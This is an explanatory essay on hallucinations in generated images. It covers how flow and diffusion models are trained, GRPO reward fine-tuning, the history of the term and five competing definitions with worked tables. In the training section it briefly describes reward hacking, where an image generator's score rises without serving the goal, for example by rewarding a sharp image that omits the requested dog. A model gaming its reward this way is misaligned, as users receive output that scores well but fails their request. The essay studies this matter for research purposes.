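# Low-level and high-level hallucinations in generated images: definitions, measurement and the link to reward hacking

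## How image generators are trained and how the word hallucination reached them

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, the prompt. The results often contain mistakes. These can include visible defects, which researchers call artifacts, such as a halo around a figure, a faint grid across the sky, or two fingers fused into one. A viewer can spot artifacts without knowing the prompt. Other mistakes are noticeable only when the viewer compares the image with the prompt, such as a blue car when the user asked for a red one. The word hallucination now covers both. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026), a paper about one way of training image generators, separates low-level hallucinations (defects in the picture) from high-level ones (mismatches of meaning). It also links the worsening of these errors to reward fine-tuning,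 a late stage of training. Judging either claim requires a rough understanding of how image generators work and what hallucination meant before people applied the word to generated images.

### From noise to picture

Suppose the prompt is "a boy and a dog on a beach". A diffusion model, or its close relative the flow model, starts from initial noise, an array of random numbers that would look like television static on a screen. The model then changes the array in small steps until it has become a picture. (Many models work on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. The principle is the same.)

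At every step a neural network takes in the array as it stands, the prompt, and the time *t*, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. For each number in the array it returns a velocity: how fast that number should rise or fall at this moment. The rule that gives a velocity for every possible array at every time is the velocity field. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, write the process as a single equation, to which the prompt *c* is added here:

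$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

Here *x_t* stands for the array at time *t*, and *θ* for the network's adjustable weights. Each step therefore depends on the array's current values, the time and the prompt. The prompt steers every step, but nothing checks at the end whether the image contains the dog.

A computer has to divide this continuous path into steps. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the default 40 steps to generate images with the flow model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The early steps fix the overall structure of the picture, and the late ones refine its details. The model therefore probably determines quite early whether there is a dog, and only later how many fingers the boy has.

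A flow model's only randomness is its initial noise, so the same noise and prompt give the same picture. Diffusion models in their original form also add a little fresh noise at each step, and this step noise becomes important in reward fine-tuning.

Other generators, called visual autoregressive models, predict an image as a series of discrete tokens, from a coarse version to finer ones. In *InfiHall-Bench*, Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined the intermediate stages of one such model, Infinity, and found that later stages rarely corrected errors in meaning. If the coarse layout contained the wrong action, the finer stages mostly refined its appearance.

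### Learning from captioned images

The network gets its velocity field from a very large collection of images with captions. This stage, pretraining, works by spoiling good images and asking the network for the way back. The training program takes a captioned photograph *x₁*, draws an array of noise *x₀*, picks a random time *t*, and blends the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The blend travels in a straight line from noise to photograph, so its velocity is the same all the way along: *x₁ − x₀*. The network sees the blend, the time and the caption, and has to predict that velocity. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between prediction and truth. Take a single pixel whose noise value is −1.2 and whose value in the photograph is 0.6. Halfway along, the blend has the value −0.3, and the right answer is a velocity of 1.8. (Papers disagree about which end of the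 path to call zero. The *Flow-GRPO* paper puts the photograph there, which flips the sign.)

The finished model has no target photograph when it generates an image. A noisy blend could have come from many photographs, and a network that minimises squared error learns the average of the velocities toward all of them. The training objective also does not separately measure whether a hand has the right number of fingers or whether a dog is present. A hand takes up a small part of most pictures, so a wrong finger adds little to the total error.

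Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, showed how pretraining alone can produce impossible images. They trained a diffusion model on small black-and-white pictures, each with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. A small fraction of the pictures it generated contained the same shape twice. Experiments with simpler data suggested that this happens because the network learns a smoothed version of the ideal function. Where the real data fall into separate clusters, the ideal function has sharp jumps between them, and smoothing those jumps causes some samples to end up in the gaps.

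### Reward fine-tuning

After pretraining, many developers train the model further using a score for each finished image. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network used in place of human judges. PickScore, one of the reward models in the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, was trained on a large set of human choices between two images made from the same prompt. It gives each image a single score that combines how well the image fits the prompt with how good it looks.

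A score can also come from a fixed rule. For prompts about counting, *Flow-GRPO* divides the difference between the number of objects shown and the number requested by the number requested, then subtracts the result from 1. A picture of three cups therefore scores 0.75 when the prompt asked for four.

The training loop of *Flow-GRPO* adapts a method from language models, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model generates a group of images for one prompt. The reward model scores each of them. Training then makes the better images of the group more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the loop goes on to the next prompt. What counts as better is the group-normalised advantage:

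$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r_i* is the score of image *i*, *G* is the number of images in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Here is a made-up group of four images for the beach prompt, with scores roughly on PickScore's scale. The mean is 22.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Image | Score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
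|---|---|---|---|
| Boy and dog, no visible defects | 22.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Boy alone, sharp and well lit | 22.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Boy and dog, six fingers on one hand | 21.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Boy alone, blurred | 21.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

The sharp picture without a dog gets a small positive advantage because its visual quality makes up for the missing dog in the single score. The formula also doesn't account for how good the group is as a whole. Adding ten points to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged, and if none of the four images had a dog, the highest-scoring one would still get a positive advantage. Tiny differences in score can also produce the same advantages as large ones. Scores of 22.007, 22.001, 21.999 and 21.993 give exactly the advantages in the table, though differences that small may be only error in the reward model.

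To act on the advantages, training has to change the probability of the steps that led to each image. This is difficult in a flow model because its steps have no randomness. Liu and colleagues therefore added noise to the steps during training and corrected the velocity to keep the overall distribution of images the same at every point in the generation process. Each step then becomes a random draw whose probability training can raise or lower, and the images in the group vary more. They also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10 when generating images for training, which made the images worse but still good enough to rank.

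An image's advantage applies equally to every step that produced it. Liu and colleagues treat this as a serious weakness in their survey of GRPO methods, because the steps that lay out the scene get the same credit or blame as the steps that draw the details. If a late step draws the boy's hand badly, training also discourages the early steps that put a dog in the picture.

The method is effective at raising the score used as the reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 63% to 95% on GenEval, an automatic test of whether images show the right objects, counts, colours and positions. The March 2026 survey counts more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025. Much of this work addresses reward hacking, in which the score rises in ways that do not help, or even harm, the goal it is meant to represent.

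### What hallucination used to mean

In computer vision, "hallucination" was first used for something useful. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, set out to design a neural network that would clean up noisy fingerprint images. Mjolsness planned to make the network produce clean, fingerprint-like stripes from random input, a stage called "hallucination", before making it respond to real prints. This stage closely resembles the way an image generator turns its initial noise into an image, although Mjolsness calculated the network's connections from idealised stripe patterns instead of training them on photographs.

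Histories of the term more often start with *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000). Baker and Kanade wanted to enlarge the faces in surveillance footage, which are often tiny. Their algorithm compared each part of a small face with the same part of many stored faces, found the closest match, and borrowed its fine detail. From a few slightly shifted copies of a face, each 12 by 16 pixels, it built an image of 96 by 128. The result showed eyebrows and lips for which the input held little evidence. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated", they wrote, using the word to describe a success. The quality of the added detail depended on how well the stored examples matched the subject. The algorithm beat a standard method of enlargement by a wide margin on faces, but did worse on a mixed set of other pictures, mostly outdoor scenes.

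In language research, the word named a fault. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that it first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any statement that the original document did not support, even a true one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition: output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". One of its examples is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source article gives 2019. As chatbots spread and people asked them questions without supplying a document, the meaning widened again to include fluent text that is factually wrong.

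By then the word's meaning had changed considerably. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched 14 databases, found 333 records that defined the term for language models, and concluded that no consistent definition existed. They also report an objection from psychiatry that a program cannot have false perceptions because it has no senses, and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of mental illness.

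Vision researchers had meanwhile begun to use the word for faults. Work on image captioning and object detection applied it to reported objects that were not in the picture. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) used it for synthetic images in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They studied models that convert one kind of medical image into another by making the results resemble a collection of target images. If sick or healthy patients are over-represented in that collection, the converted image may show features that the patient does not have, so the researchers warned doctors against interpreting such images directly. The word was therefore used for a fault in image synthesis some years before text-to-image models came into wide use, and its negative sense did not come from language research alone.

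*Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024) extends the word "hallucination" from factual errors in text to factual errors in generated images, such as a molecule with the wrong number of hydrogen atoms. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also counts conflicts with world knowledge, but describes a shift toward mismatches between image and prompt. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) reserves the word for what a model adds beyond the prompt.

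### Six fingers and a missing dog

An image generator might get the light and the face right for the prompt "a woman waving from a train window" but draw six fingers on the raised hand. For "a boy and a dog on a beach", it might leave out the dog but produce an image that could pass for a holiday photograph, with every finger in place.

Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as a sample that the real data would never, or almost never, produce. The waving hand is their own example. They trained a model on 5,000 images of hands, without prompts, and it generated hands with extra and missing fingers. The beach picture does not qualify under this definition, since boys often stand alone on beaches. Qiao and colleagues define a hallucination as content that contradicts or omits something the prompt explicitly requires. Under their definition, the beach picture qualifies but the hand does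 not, because a prompt for a waving woman would not normally specify five fingers.

Older uses of "hallucination" mostly concerned something extra, such as an eyebrow, a sign of disease or an unsupported sentence. A sixth finger fits that pattern, but a missing dog is an omission. The older uses therefore leave open whether these are one kind of failure that deserves one name, or whether the two pictures have nothing in common except that neither is what the user wanted.

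## What counts as a hallucination in a generated image

Researchers have no universally accepted definition of a hallucination in a generated image, as Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *RODS*, a paper on detecting and correcting faulty images. Five definitions now in use differ enough that the same image can be a hallucination under one and acceptable under another.

### Artifacts and implausible objects

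Tian and colleagues say that an image generator typically hallucinates when it creates "visual artifacts or implausible objects". They also define hallucination more technically, as sampling from outside the true distribution of the model's training data. They worked mostly with models that take no prompt, so their definition doesn't cover images that leave out something the prompt asked for, such as a dog.

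The researchers also needed a definition that people could apply by eye. Members of their lab labelled generated faces using perception and common sense, and sorted generated hands into seven categories: normal, extra fingers, missing fingers, incorrect finger structure, abnormal palm, multiple hands, and unrecognisable or implausible. They found hallucinations in 8 of 1,080 animal faces, 40 of 1,080 human faces and 169 of 900 hands. Some of that difference may arise because most people know exactly what a hand should look like, while fewer would notice a fault in a cat's face. The paper's correction method visibly improved seven animal faces that nobody had marked as faulty.

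### Conflict with the prompt or with known facts

Chen and colleagues define a hallucination as anything in a model's output that conflicts with its input (a faithfulness hallucination) or with "established world knowledge" (a factuality hallucination).

Faithfulness hallucinations come at three levels. At the object level, the model draws the wrong object, such as pears instead of peaches. At the attribute level, it gives an object the wrong property, such as making a clock triangular instead of oval. At the scene level, it arranges the right objects wrongly, such as placing a computer mouse above a book instead of to its right. Factuality hallucinations can conflict with common knowledge, as when the model draws a mountain landscape for a prompt that should evoke the pyramids. They can also conflict with specialist knowledge, as when a laser beam enters glass without bending.

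Chen and colleagues wanted one definition for models that draw pictures from text and models that describe pictures in text, because researchers increasingly use each kind to check the other. The line between faithfulness and factuality is not always clear. One of their specialist examples, an X-ray that shows the abdomen instead of the expected chest, could just as well be a failure to follow the prompt. Qiao and colleagues deliberately leave world knowledge out of their definition because they wanted to test only whether a model could draw what the prompt stated. If a prompt depends on outside knowledge, a wrong picture may mean that the model misunderstood the request.

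### Content that nobody asked for

In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban define hallucination in nearly the opposite way, as what a model adds to the prompt because of its learned biases. Leaving out a requested dog is therefore a failure of prompt alignment (how well an image shows what its prompt asks for), not a hallucination.

They describe three types:

- An object hallucination is an extra thing, such as a rider when the prompt was just "a horse". Formally, if the prompt names a set of objects *O* and the image contains a non-empty set *O′* with *O′ ∩ O = ∅*, then *O′* is an object hallucination.
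- An attribute hallucination is a property that the prompt does not imply. The prompt "a wedding cake" may always produce a tall, tiered, white cake, and "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat.
- A relation hallucination is an unrequested connection between things that the prompt does name. For "a man and a dog", the man is walking the dog on a leash.

The "upper bound" in the title is a criticism of how researchers test image generators. Most tests check whether everything in the prompt appears in the picture, which Kasaei and Rohban call a lower bound. If the prompt asks for a horse, a model that always adds a rider can still get full marks because the horse is there. An upper bound would also account for what else appears. The term is not meant in the mathematical sense, and this short position paper proposes no score and reports no experiments.

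A picture has to include details that a sentence can leave open. A painter asked for a horse has to choose a coat colour, a pose, a background and a time of day, none of which the request specifies. Taken literally, the formal definitions would therefore make every picture of a horse a hallucination. Kasaei and Rohban partly accept this objection when they write that unrequested relations are "not errors per se".

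When a prompt leaves a detail open, the best way to judge whether the result is a hallucination is to look at many images instead of one. Several of the examples contain the word "consistently" or "always", although the formal definitions do not. One white wedding cake is just one possible output. But if a hundred different arrays of initial noise all produce white cakes, the model probably can't produce much else unless the user asks for it.

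I think this reply works, but it changes the definition.

On this view, a hallucination is a tendency of the model, so it can't be identified from a single picture. Identifying one also requires a baseline. Suppose 95 of 100 generated wedding cakes are white. If 95% of the wedding cakes in the training photographs are white too, the model has copied its data accurately, but if only 60% are, it has exaggerated. Kasaei and Rohban would probably object in both cases, because they want the model to stay neutral where the prompt doesn't specify something. Neutrality is hard to define for cakes, since giving every colour an equal share would make unusual colours such as green common.

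*Hallucination Behavior in Multimodal LLMs Across Agricultural Image Interpretation and Generation Tasks* (2026) narrows the definition differently, to additions that the prompt didn't specify and that "hold no agronomic significance". In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash added irrigation channels and flooded areas to a picture of a nitrogen-deficient rice field. But farmers commonly grow rice in flooded fields, so these additions could pass as ordinary scenery.

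### Images that the real data would never contain

Aithal and colleagues give the most exact definition. If *q(x)* is the probability density of the real data at image *x*, the hallucinations are the set

$$H_\epsilon(q) = \{x : q(x) < \epsilon\}$$

where *ε* is zero or vanishingly small. They wanted to explain where such images come from, and their answer is mode interpolation. A mode is a cluster where real data are common. In mode interpolation, the model generates something between two clusters, where there are no real data.

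The effect is easiest to see with single numbers instead of images. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, then generated 100 million more. Some landed in the gaps between clusters. The middle of a gap is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so the true distribution almost never produces a number there. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers fell into the wider gap. More training data and more generation steps also reduced the number of stray points. In two dimensions, with 25 clusters in a square grid, stray points appeared only between nearest neighbouring clusters.

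The network learns a smoothed version of the score, which gives the direction in which the data become more probable at each point. The true score changes direction at the midpoint between two clusters, pointing toward the nearer cluster on each side. The learned score is too weak near the midpoint to move every sample into a cluster. When Aithal and colleagues used the true score instead, the stray samples disappeared.

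With images, the blending can happen in the network's internal representation rather than pixel by pixel. In the experiment with triangles, squares and pentagons, pictures with a square near the top and pictures with a square near the bottom occupied separate regions of that representation, and the impossible pictures, with two squares, lay between them. About 5% of the generated pictures repeated a shape.

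Extending the explanation from squares to fingers is mostly an analogy, because Aithal and colleagues did not identify the clusters that a six-fingered hand falls between. They did find that in both kinds of hallucination, the model's prediction of the finished picture keeps changing late in generation. Discarding samples with this symptom removed about 95% of hallucinations in the toy experiments while keeping at least 95% of the good samples. For hands, it removed 80% of hallucinations and kept 81% of the good samples, which supports the link but doesn't prove it.

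Later work complicates the explanation. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of generating from the same trained model: DDPM, which adds noise at each step, and DDIM, which doesn't. It proves that, even with the exact score, a DDIM sample can get stuck near the midpoint between two clusters, while the noise in DDPM can free a stuck sample. The proof doesn't show how often samples get stuck, and the paper notes that with an exact score both methods should produce the same overall distribution under mild conditions. In experiments with a learned score, however, DDIM hallucinated far more.

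Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, call mode interpolation a partial explanation. They estimated the number of independent directions in which a model could vary each of 128 generated hands, and this number tended to be higher for faulty hands. They interpret this to mean that the model has wrongly learned that the number of fingers can vary, much as skin tone can.

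Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, point out that some interpolation is desirable. A hand with a skin tone between two in the data is still realistic, but a hand between two finger positions may have an extra finger. The formula allows for the new skin tone if *q* covers human hands in general. But the photographs in the hand experiment came from 190 people, and if *q* covers only those photographs, a new skin tone could also count as a hallucination.

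Nobody can calculate *q* for a large text-to-image model. Its training data probably include cartoon characters with four fingers and a few photographs of people born with six. Triaridis and colleagues accept that hallucinations "cannot be strictly defined" even for ImageNet, a standard collection of varied photographs, and use indirect measures there.

### Restored images that look real but are wrong

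Image restoration means recovering a good image from a poor one, such as a sharp brain scan from the output of a weak MRI machine. In experiments, researchers can degrade a good scan, ask a model to restore it and compare the result with the original, which serves as the ground truth. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but incorrect structures absent in the ground truth".

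A hallucination in a restored image is intrinsic if it conflicts with the poor scan, and extrinsic if it fits the poor scan but differs from the original. Suppose the degradation replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the true values are 10 and 30. The poor scan then contains 20. A restoration with the values 25 and 35 averages 30, which conflicts with the scan, so the error is intrinsic. A restoration with 15 and 25 averages 20, which fits the scan, but the values are still wrong. This error is extrinsic, and comparing the restoration with the scan won't reveal it.

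Studying such errors requires labelled examples, but people label them unreliably. When two experts marked hallucinated regions in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues therefore made hallucinations on purpose. They trained a diffusion model on good brain scans and used it to restore degraded ones. In one to three small patches per image, they pushed the generation steps away from the degraded scan to create intrinsic hallucinations, or away from the original while keeping the result consistent with the degraded scan to create extrinsic ones. They stopped pushing shortly before the end, which let the model turn the patch into normal-looking tissue. They produced 1,450 images of each type, plus 1,450 ordinary restorations.

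To check that the anatomy had changed, they divided each patch into tissue types and compared the result with the original scan. Intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, fell from 0.86 for ordinary restorations to 0.36 for the altered ones. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from ordinary restorations were right only 50.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing, so a scan can look fine and still have the wrong anatomy. These results don't show how often restoration models make such errors unaided, because Kim and colleagues forced them.

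Text-to-image generation has no original to compare with, since many different pictures fit a prompt such as "a boy and a dog on a beach". Restored telescope images and photographs can be compared with an original, but Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) report in *CHEM* that there is still no consensus on how to detect or quantify hallucinations in them.

### Six pictures under five definitions

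The table applies each definition, as worded, to six pictures. It uses Kasaei and Rohban's formal definitions, which apply to single images. For Kim and colleagues, it treats each picture as a restoration of a photograph without the fault or addition.

| Picture | Artifact or implausible object (Tian and colleagues) | Conflict with prompt or facts (Chen and colleagues) | Unrequested content (Kasaei and Rohban) | Outside the real data (Aithal and colleagues) | Realistic but wrong restoration (Kim and colleagues) |
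|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving woman with six fingers on one hand | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if the data contain only five-fingered hands | Yes |
| Boy on a beach without the requested dog | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Horse with an unrequested rider | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Roman senator wearing a wristwatch | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Depends on the data | Yes |
| Faint grid pattern across the sky | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if the data contain no such grids | No |
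| White, tiered wedding cake when the prompt gave no details | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the original cake looked different |

The definitions come closest to agreeing on the six-fingered hand. It is a doubtful case under Kasaei and Rohban's definition because nobody asked for the extra finger, but the finger doesn't reflect a stereotype about hands. The missing dog is clearly a hallucination only under Chen and colleagues' definition. It is borderline under Kim and colleagues' definition because their wording requires an incorrect structure in the image, but their formulas would also cover something the restoration had removed.

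### Whether a hallucination has to look plausible

Kim and colleagues require hallucinations to look real, which makes sense in medicine because a doctor will probably disregard an obvious smear on a scan but may act on a convincing false lesion. The supplement to *HalluGen* describes checkerboard patterns as artifacts rather than hallucinations, and Kim and colleagues' measure filters out such fine patterns before comparing two images.

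Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, apply a similar condition to hands. They trained models on pictures with fixed numbers of objects, including hands with exactly five fingers. They classify a generated hand with six fingers as a counting hallucination only if the image is clear enough to count the fingers. Severely deformed fingers are a "non-counting failure". The distinction seems useful because the rate of non-counting failures correlated strongly with standard measures of image quality, but the rate of counting hallucinations correlated only weakly. A model can therefore do well on those measures and still often generate the wrong number of fingers.

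Other researchers are less consistent about whether hallucinations must look plausible. Chen and colleagues introduce hallucinations as content that appears plausible, but their definition doesn't require it. Tian and colleagues describe hallucinated images as superficially plausible, yet one of their categories is for unrecognisable hands. Plausibility also depends on how closely someone looks, since a viewer can miss a sixth finger at a glance but notice it when counting. Strictly requiring plausibility would exclude grid patterns and the worst deformities, which the two-level division treats as low-level hallucinations.

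### What a hallucination has to contradict

The definitions also differ on whether to check an image against the prompt, world knowledge, the training data or an original image. Kasaei and Rohban do not require a contradiction, so they count an added rider as a hallucination even though it is compatible with the prompt "a horse".

These standards can conflict. Suppose a user asks for a horse with eight legs, like Odin's horse in Norse myth. Under a literal reading of Chen and colleagues' definition, the image is a hallucination whether the horse has eight legs, which contradicts world knowledge, or four, which contradicts the prompt. The sensible solution is to judge the image against the prompt, and use world knowledge only for details the prompt doesn't specify.

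But when a prompt leaves out a detail, users don't always expect the usual case. Someone who asks for a waving woman expects five fingers on each hand without saying so, while someone who asks for a wedding cake without naming a colour may accept several. A six-fingered hand is wrong because it departs from the usual case, whereas Kasaei and Rohban's complaint about the cake is that the model always makes it white.

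## What low-level and high-level mean, and which errors fit neither

Sorting errors into two levels is one way around these disagreements, because a six-fingered hand and a missing dog can then both be called hallucinations but be judged by different standards. Liu and colleagues describe the division most clearly in their survey of GRPO methods. They define low-level hallucinations as perceptual errors, such as artifacts and deformations, and high-level hallucinations as semantic errors, such as missing objects and incorrect attributes.

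They use this wording to summarise Tan, Liu and colleagues' results in *ConsistentRFT*, the February 2026 version of the paper on Dual-Grained Policy Optimization. *ConsistentRFT* itself distinguishes the levels less clearly. Its abstract calls both "perceptual", and its high-level scores count over-sharpening, irrelevant details and grid patterns, not missing objects. Liu and colleagues are inconsistent too, because they describe visual hallucinations in general as plausible content that conflicts with the prompt, which doesn't fit most low-level errors.

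### Three questions in one word

The standard examples are easy to sort into low-level and high-level because they differ in several ways at once. A halo is a thin band of false brightness around a figure. A viewer can see it without recognizing the figure, and it is a defect whatever the prompt asked for. A missing dog changes the whole scene. A viewer has to know something about what dogs look like to notice it, and it is an error only because the prompt mentioned a dog.

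The word "level" therefore covers three separate questions:

- Extent: does the error affect a small area or the whole picture?
- Knowledge: can a viewer notice it from patterns of pixels, or only by recognising objects and what they mean?
- Standard: does the picture conflict with itself, with the world or with the prompt?

A picture conflicts with itself when one part doesn't fit the rest, as when a grid runs across an otherwise smooth sky. The questions about extent and knowledge each have two possible answers and the question about the standard has three, so there are twelve combinations. The halo and the missing dog are two of them. The table applies the questions to seven cases, most of them harder to classify than those two.

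| Error | Extent | Knowledge | Standard | Level in the survey's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint grid over the whole picture | Whole picture | Pixel patterns | The picture itself | Low |
| Six-fingered hand | Small area | Objects | The world | Low, as a deformation |
| Small scarf that is blue instead of red | Small area | Objects and colours | The prompt | High |
| Missing dog | No location | Objects | The prompt | High |
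| Garbled lettering on a sign | Small area | Letters and words | The world, or the prompt if it gave the text | Either or both |
| Film grain that the prompt requested | Whole picture | Pixel patterns | The prompt | No error if present, unclear if absent |
| Unrequested extra object | Usually a small area | Objects | The prompt, which doesn't mention it | Unclear |

The easiest meaning of "level" to rule out is how much of the image an error covers. The grid is a low-level error even though it covers the whole image. A scarf of the wrong colour is a high-level error, even if it measures only 60 by 100 pixels, about 0.6% of a 1,024 by 1,024 image.

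Sorting errors by the knowledge needed to spot them works better, but it fails for a six-fingered hand. Every finger can have convincing skin, nails and shadows, so no small patch of the picture looks wrong, and the viewer has to recognise a hand and count its fingers. Noticing four cups when the prompt asked for three takes the same skill, and that would be a high-level error. If the prompt had been "a hand with five fingers", the finger count in the same picture would also contradict the prompt, so the error would belong to both levels.

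The remaining criterion, the standard, does match the four cases that can be classified from the survey's wording. The grid and the hand are wrong for almost any prompt, while the scarf and the dog are wrong only because they don't match this one. I think this is the most useful reading of the two levels, though it isn't what the words "low" and "high" suggest.

Film grain shows that the standard for judging an image can be independent of the other two questions. If a user asks for "a grainy 1970s photograph", a program that analyzes only pixels may count the grain as noise and lower the image's score, even though the user asked for it. If the model leaves the grain out, the image doesn't match the prompt. That error is in the texture of the whole image, so detecting it doesn't require recognizing objects.

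Extra objects are hard to classify because the prompt doesn't mention them. A parasol in the background is ordinary scenery for "a boy and a dog on a beach" but contradicts "an empty beach". A second dog is harder to judge, since "a dog" could mean exactly one or at least one. Kasaei and Rohban would count all of these additions as hallucinations, but the survey's examples of high-level errors don't show how to treat them.

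### Garbled lettering

A user asks an image model for a café sign that reads OPEN. One image shows OPNE in clean, even capitals. Another spells the word correctly, but the P is broken and the letters sit at uneven heights. Both signs are faulty, and a user who wants a usable sign may not care about the difference.

*TIQA* (Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic correctness, meaning what the text says, from the quality of its rendering, and aims to score only the rendering. Under this definition, the broken OPEN must get a lower score than the clean OPNE. The researchers cut pieces of lettering out of images from 12 generators and recruited people online to rate 10,000 of these pieces from 0 to 5, with at least 50 ratings for each. Raters first had to answer at least eight of ten test questions correctly, and were told to ignore meaning and spelling "as much as possible".

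The separation is not complete. In a second study, with whole images, Koltsov and colleagues told raters to ignore whether the text was correct but to mark down substituted characters, which can be both rendering faults and spelling mistakes. Appearance also overlaps with legibility, because letters that look bad are often hard to read. Confidence scores from text-recognition software had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings of appearance, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfect straight line.

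### Marks on the picture and marks on the prompt

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, came close to dividing errors by the standard they are judged against. They collected feedback on about 18,000 images, mostly from versions of Stable Diffusion. Three annotators per image marked places that were implausible or contained artifacts, and separately marked places that didn't match the prompt. They then clicked on the prompt words that were depicted wrongly and scored the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, alignment with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

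Under the instructions, artifacts included distorted, missing or extra body parts, distorted objects, unrealistic content, and text that was distorted, nonsensical or misspelled. The clean OPNE would therefore be an artifact by this definition, although Koltsov and colleagues deliberately exclude spelling from their score.

Most of these rules came with the condition "unless specified in the text caption", so a sixth finger was fine if the prompt asked for an alien with six fingers. This means that a viewer can suspect an artifact from the picture alone but may need the prompt to confirm it. The missing dog is still a different kind of error, because the prompt is what makes it an error, whereas the prompt can only excuse a sixth finger. The rules on excessive blur had no such condition, so an annotator who followed them literally would have penalised blur that the user had asked for.

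Annotators marked a wrong colour by clicking on both the word in the prompt and the object in the image. A missing object has no place in the image to mark, so the instructions told them to click only on the word. They also clicked only on the word for wrong counts and wrong positions, even though the objects were visible.

Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict the annotators' marks, and it predicted implausible regions much better than mismatched ones. On images that had such marks, its maps correlated with the annotators' maps at 0.56 for implausibility and 0.21 for mismatches. They suspect that mismatched regions are less well defined, which would make the annotations noisier. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how annotators should label absent objects.

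Their two categories still combine errors that the three questions separate. A blurred face, a sixth finger and a lamp floating in mid-air all count against plausibility. A viewer can see the blur as a pattern of pixels, but needs to know something about hands or gravity to recognize the finger or the lamp as an error.

### Schemes with more categories

*VIGIL* (Wojciechowicz, Łubniewska et al., 2026) sorts hallucinations into five categories for a related task, image recontextualisation, in which a model receives pictures of one or two objects, a picture of a background, and a prompt that explains how to combine them. For example, it might have to put a particular sofa and armchair into a particular dining room. The researchers made 1,269 such images with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and found hallucinations in 1,024 of them.

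They started without fixed categories. They studied an initial set of images, then merged, split and redefined categories over several rounds of trial annotation until the same ones worked for clothing, furniture, cosmetics, electronics and cars. The table's column on what the viewer compares the result with is an interpretation of their definitions.

| Category | Example | Compared with | Errors found |
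|---|---|---|---|
| Object visual fidelity | An armchair becomes a rocking chair | The picture of the object | 574 |
| Spatial and instructional fidelity | The sofa is not against the wall | The prompt | 402 |
| Physical and integration fidelity | A chair casts no shadow | The world and the rest of the scene | 330 |
| Background fidelity | The walls change colour | The picture of the background | 127 |
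| Object omission | A cabinet is missing | The prompt | 69 |

The first four categories each have a different standard, which supports sorting errors this way. The support is limited because the task supplies two of the standards as pictures, such as the reference sofa, and an ordinary text-to-image model receives no reference pictures.

The scheme has no separate category for low-level errors. Visual artifacts from inserting an object fall under physical and integration fidelity, along with wrong shadows and wrong scale. Distorted lettering on a licence plate falls under object visual fidelity, and it accounted for 67% of the altered objects that annotators recorded in the car images. Unwanted extra objects fall under spatial and instructional fidelity. Missing objects have their own category, although misplaced objects are also failures to follow the prompt. This separation is practical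 because a program can examine a misplaced chair but has to search the whole picture before reporting that a chair is missing.

The extra categories show differences that two totals might hide. Errors in the appearance of objects affected 73.3% of the furniture images but only 23.8% of the cosmetics images. In the cosmetics images, physical errors were the most common kind, at 51.1%. The product usually looked right but often didn't fit into the scene.

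Automatic detectors also performed very differently across the categories. Wojciechowicz and colleagues compared their own multi-stage program with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can answer questions about images and text. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector finds most of the real errors and raises few false alarms. For missing objects, Gemini scored 0.55 and the program 0.10. For the appearance of objects, Gemini scored 0.14 and the program 0.26. The study also used Gemini to match reported errors to the human annotations, so Gemini's scores may be too high. The survey would class both a missing cabinet and a sofa of the wrong colour as high-level errors, but neither detector was better at finding both kinds.

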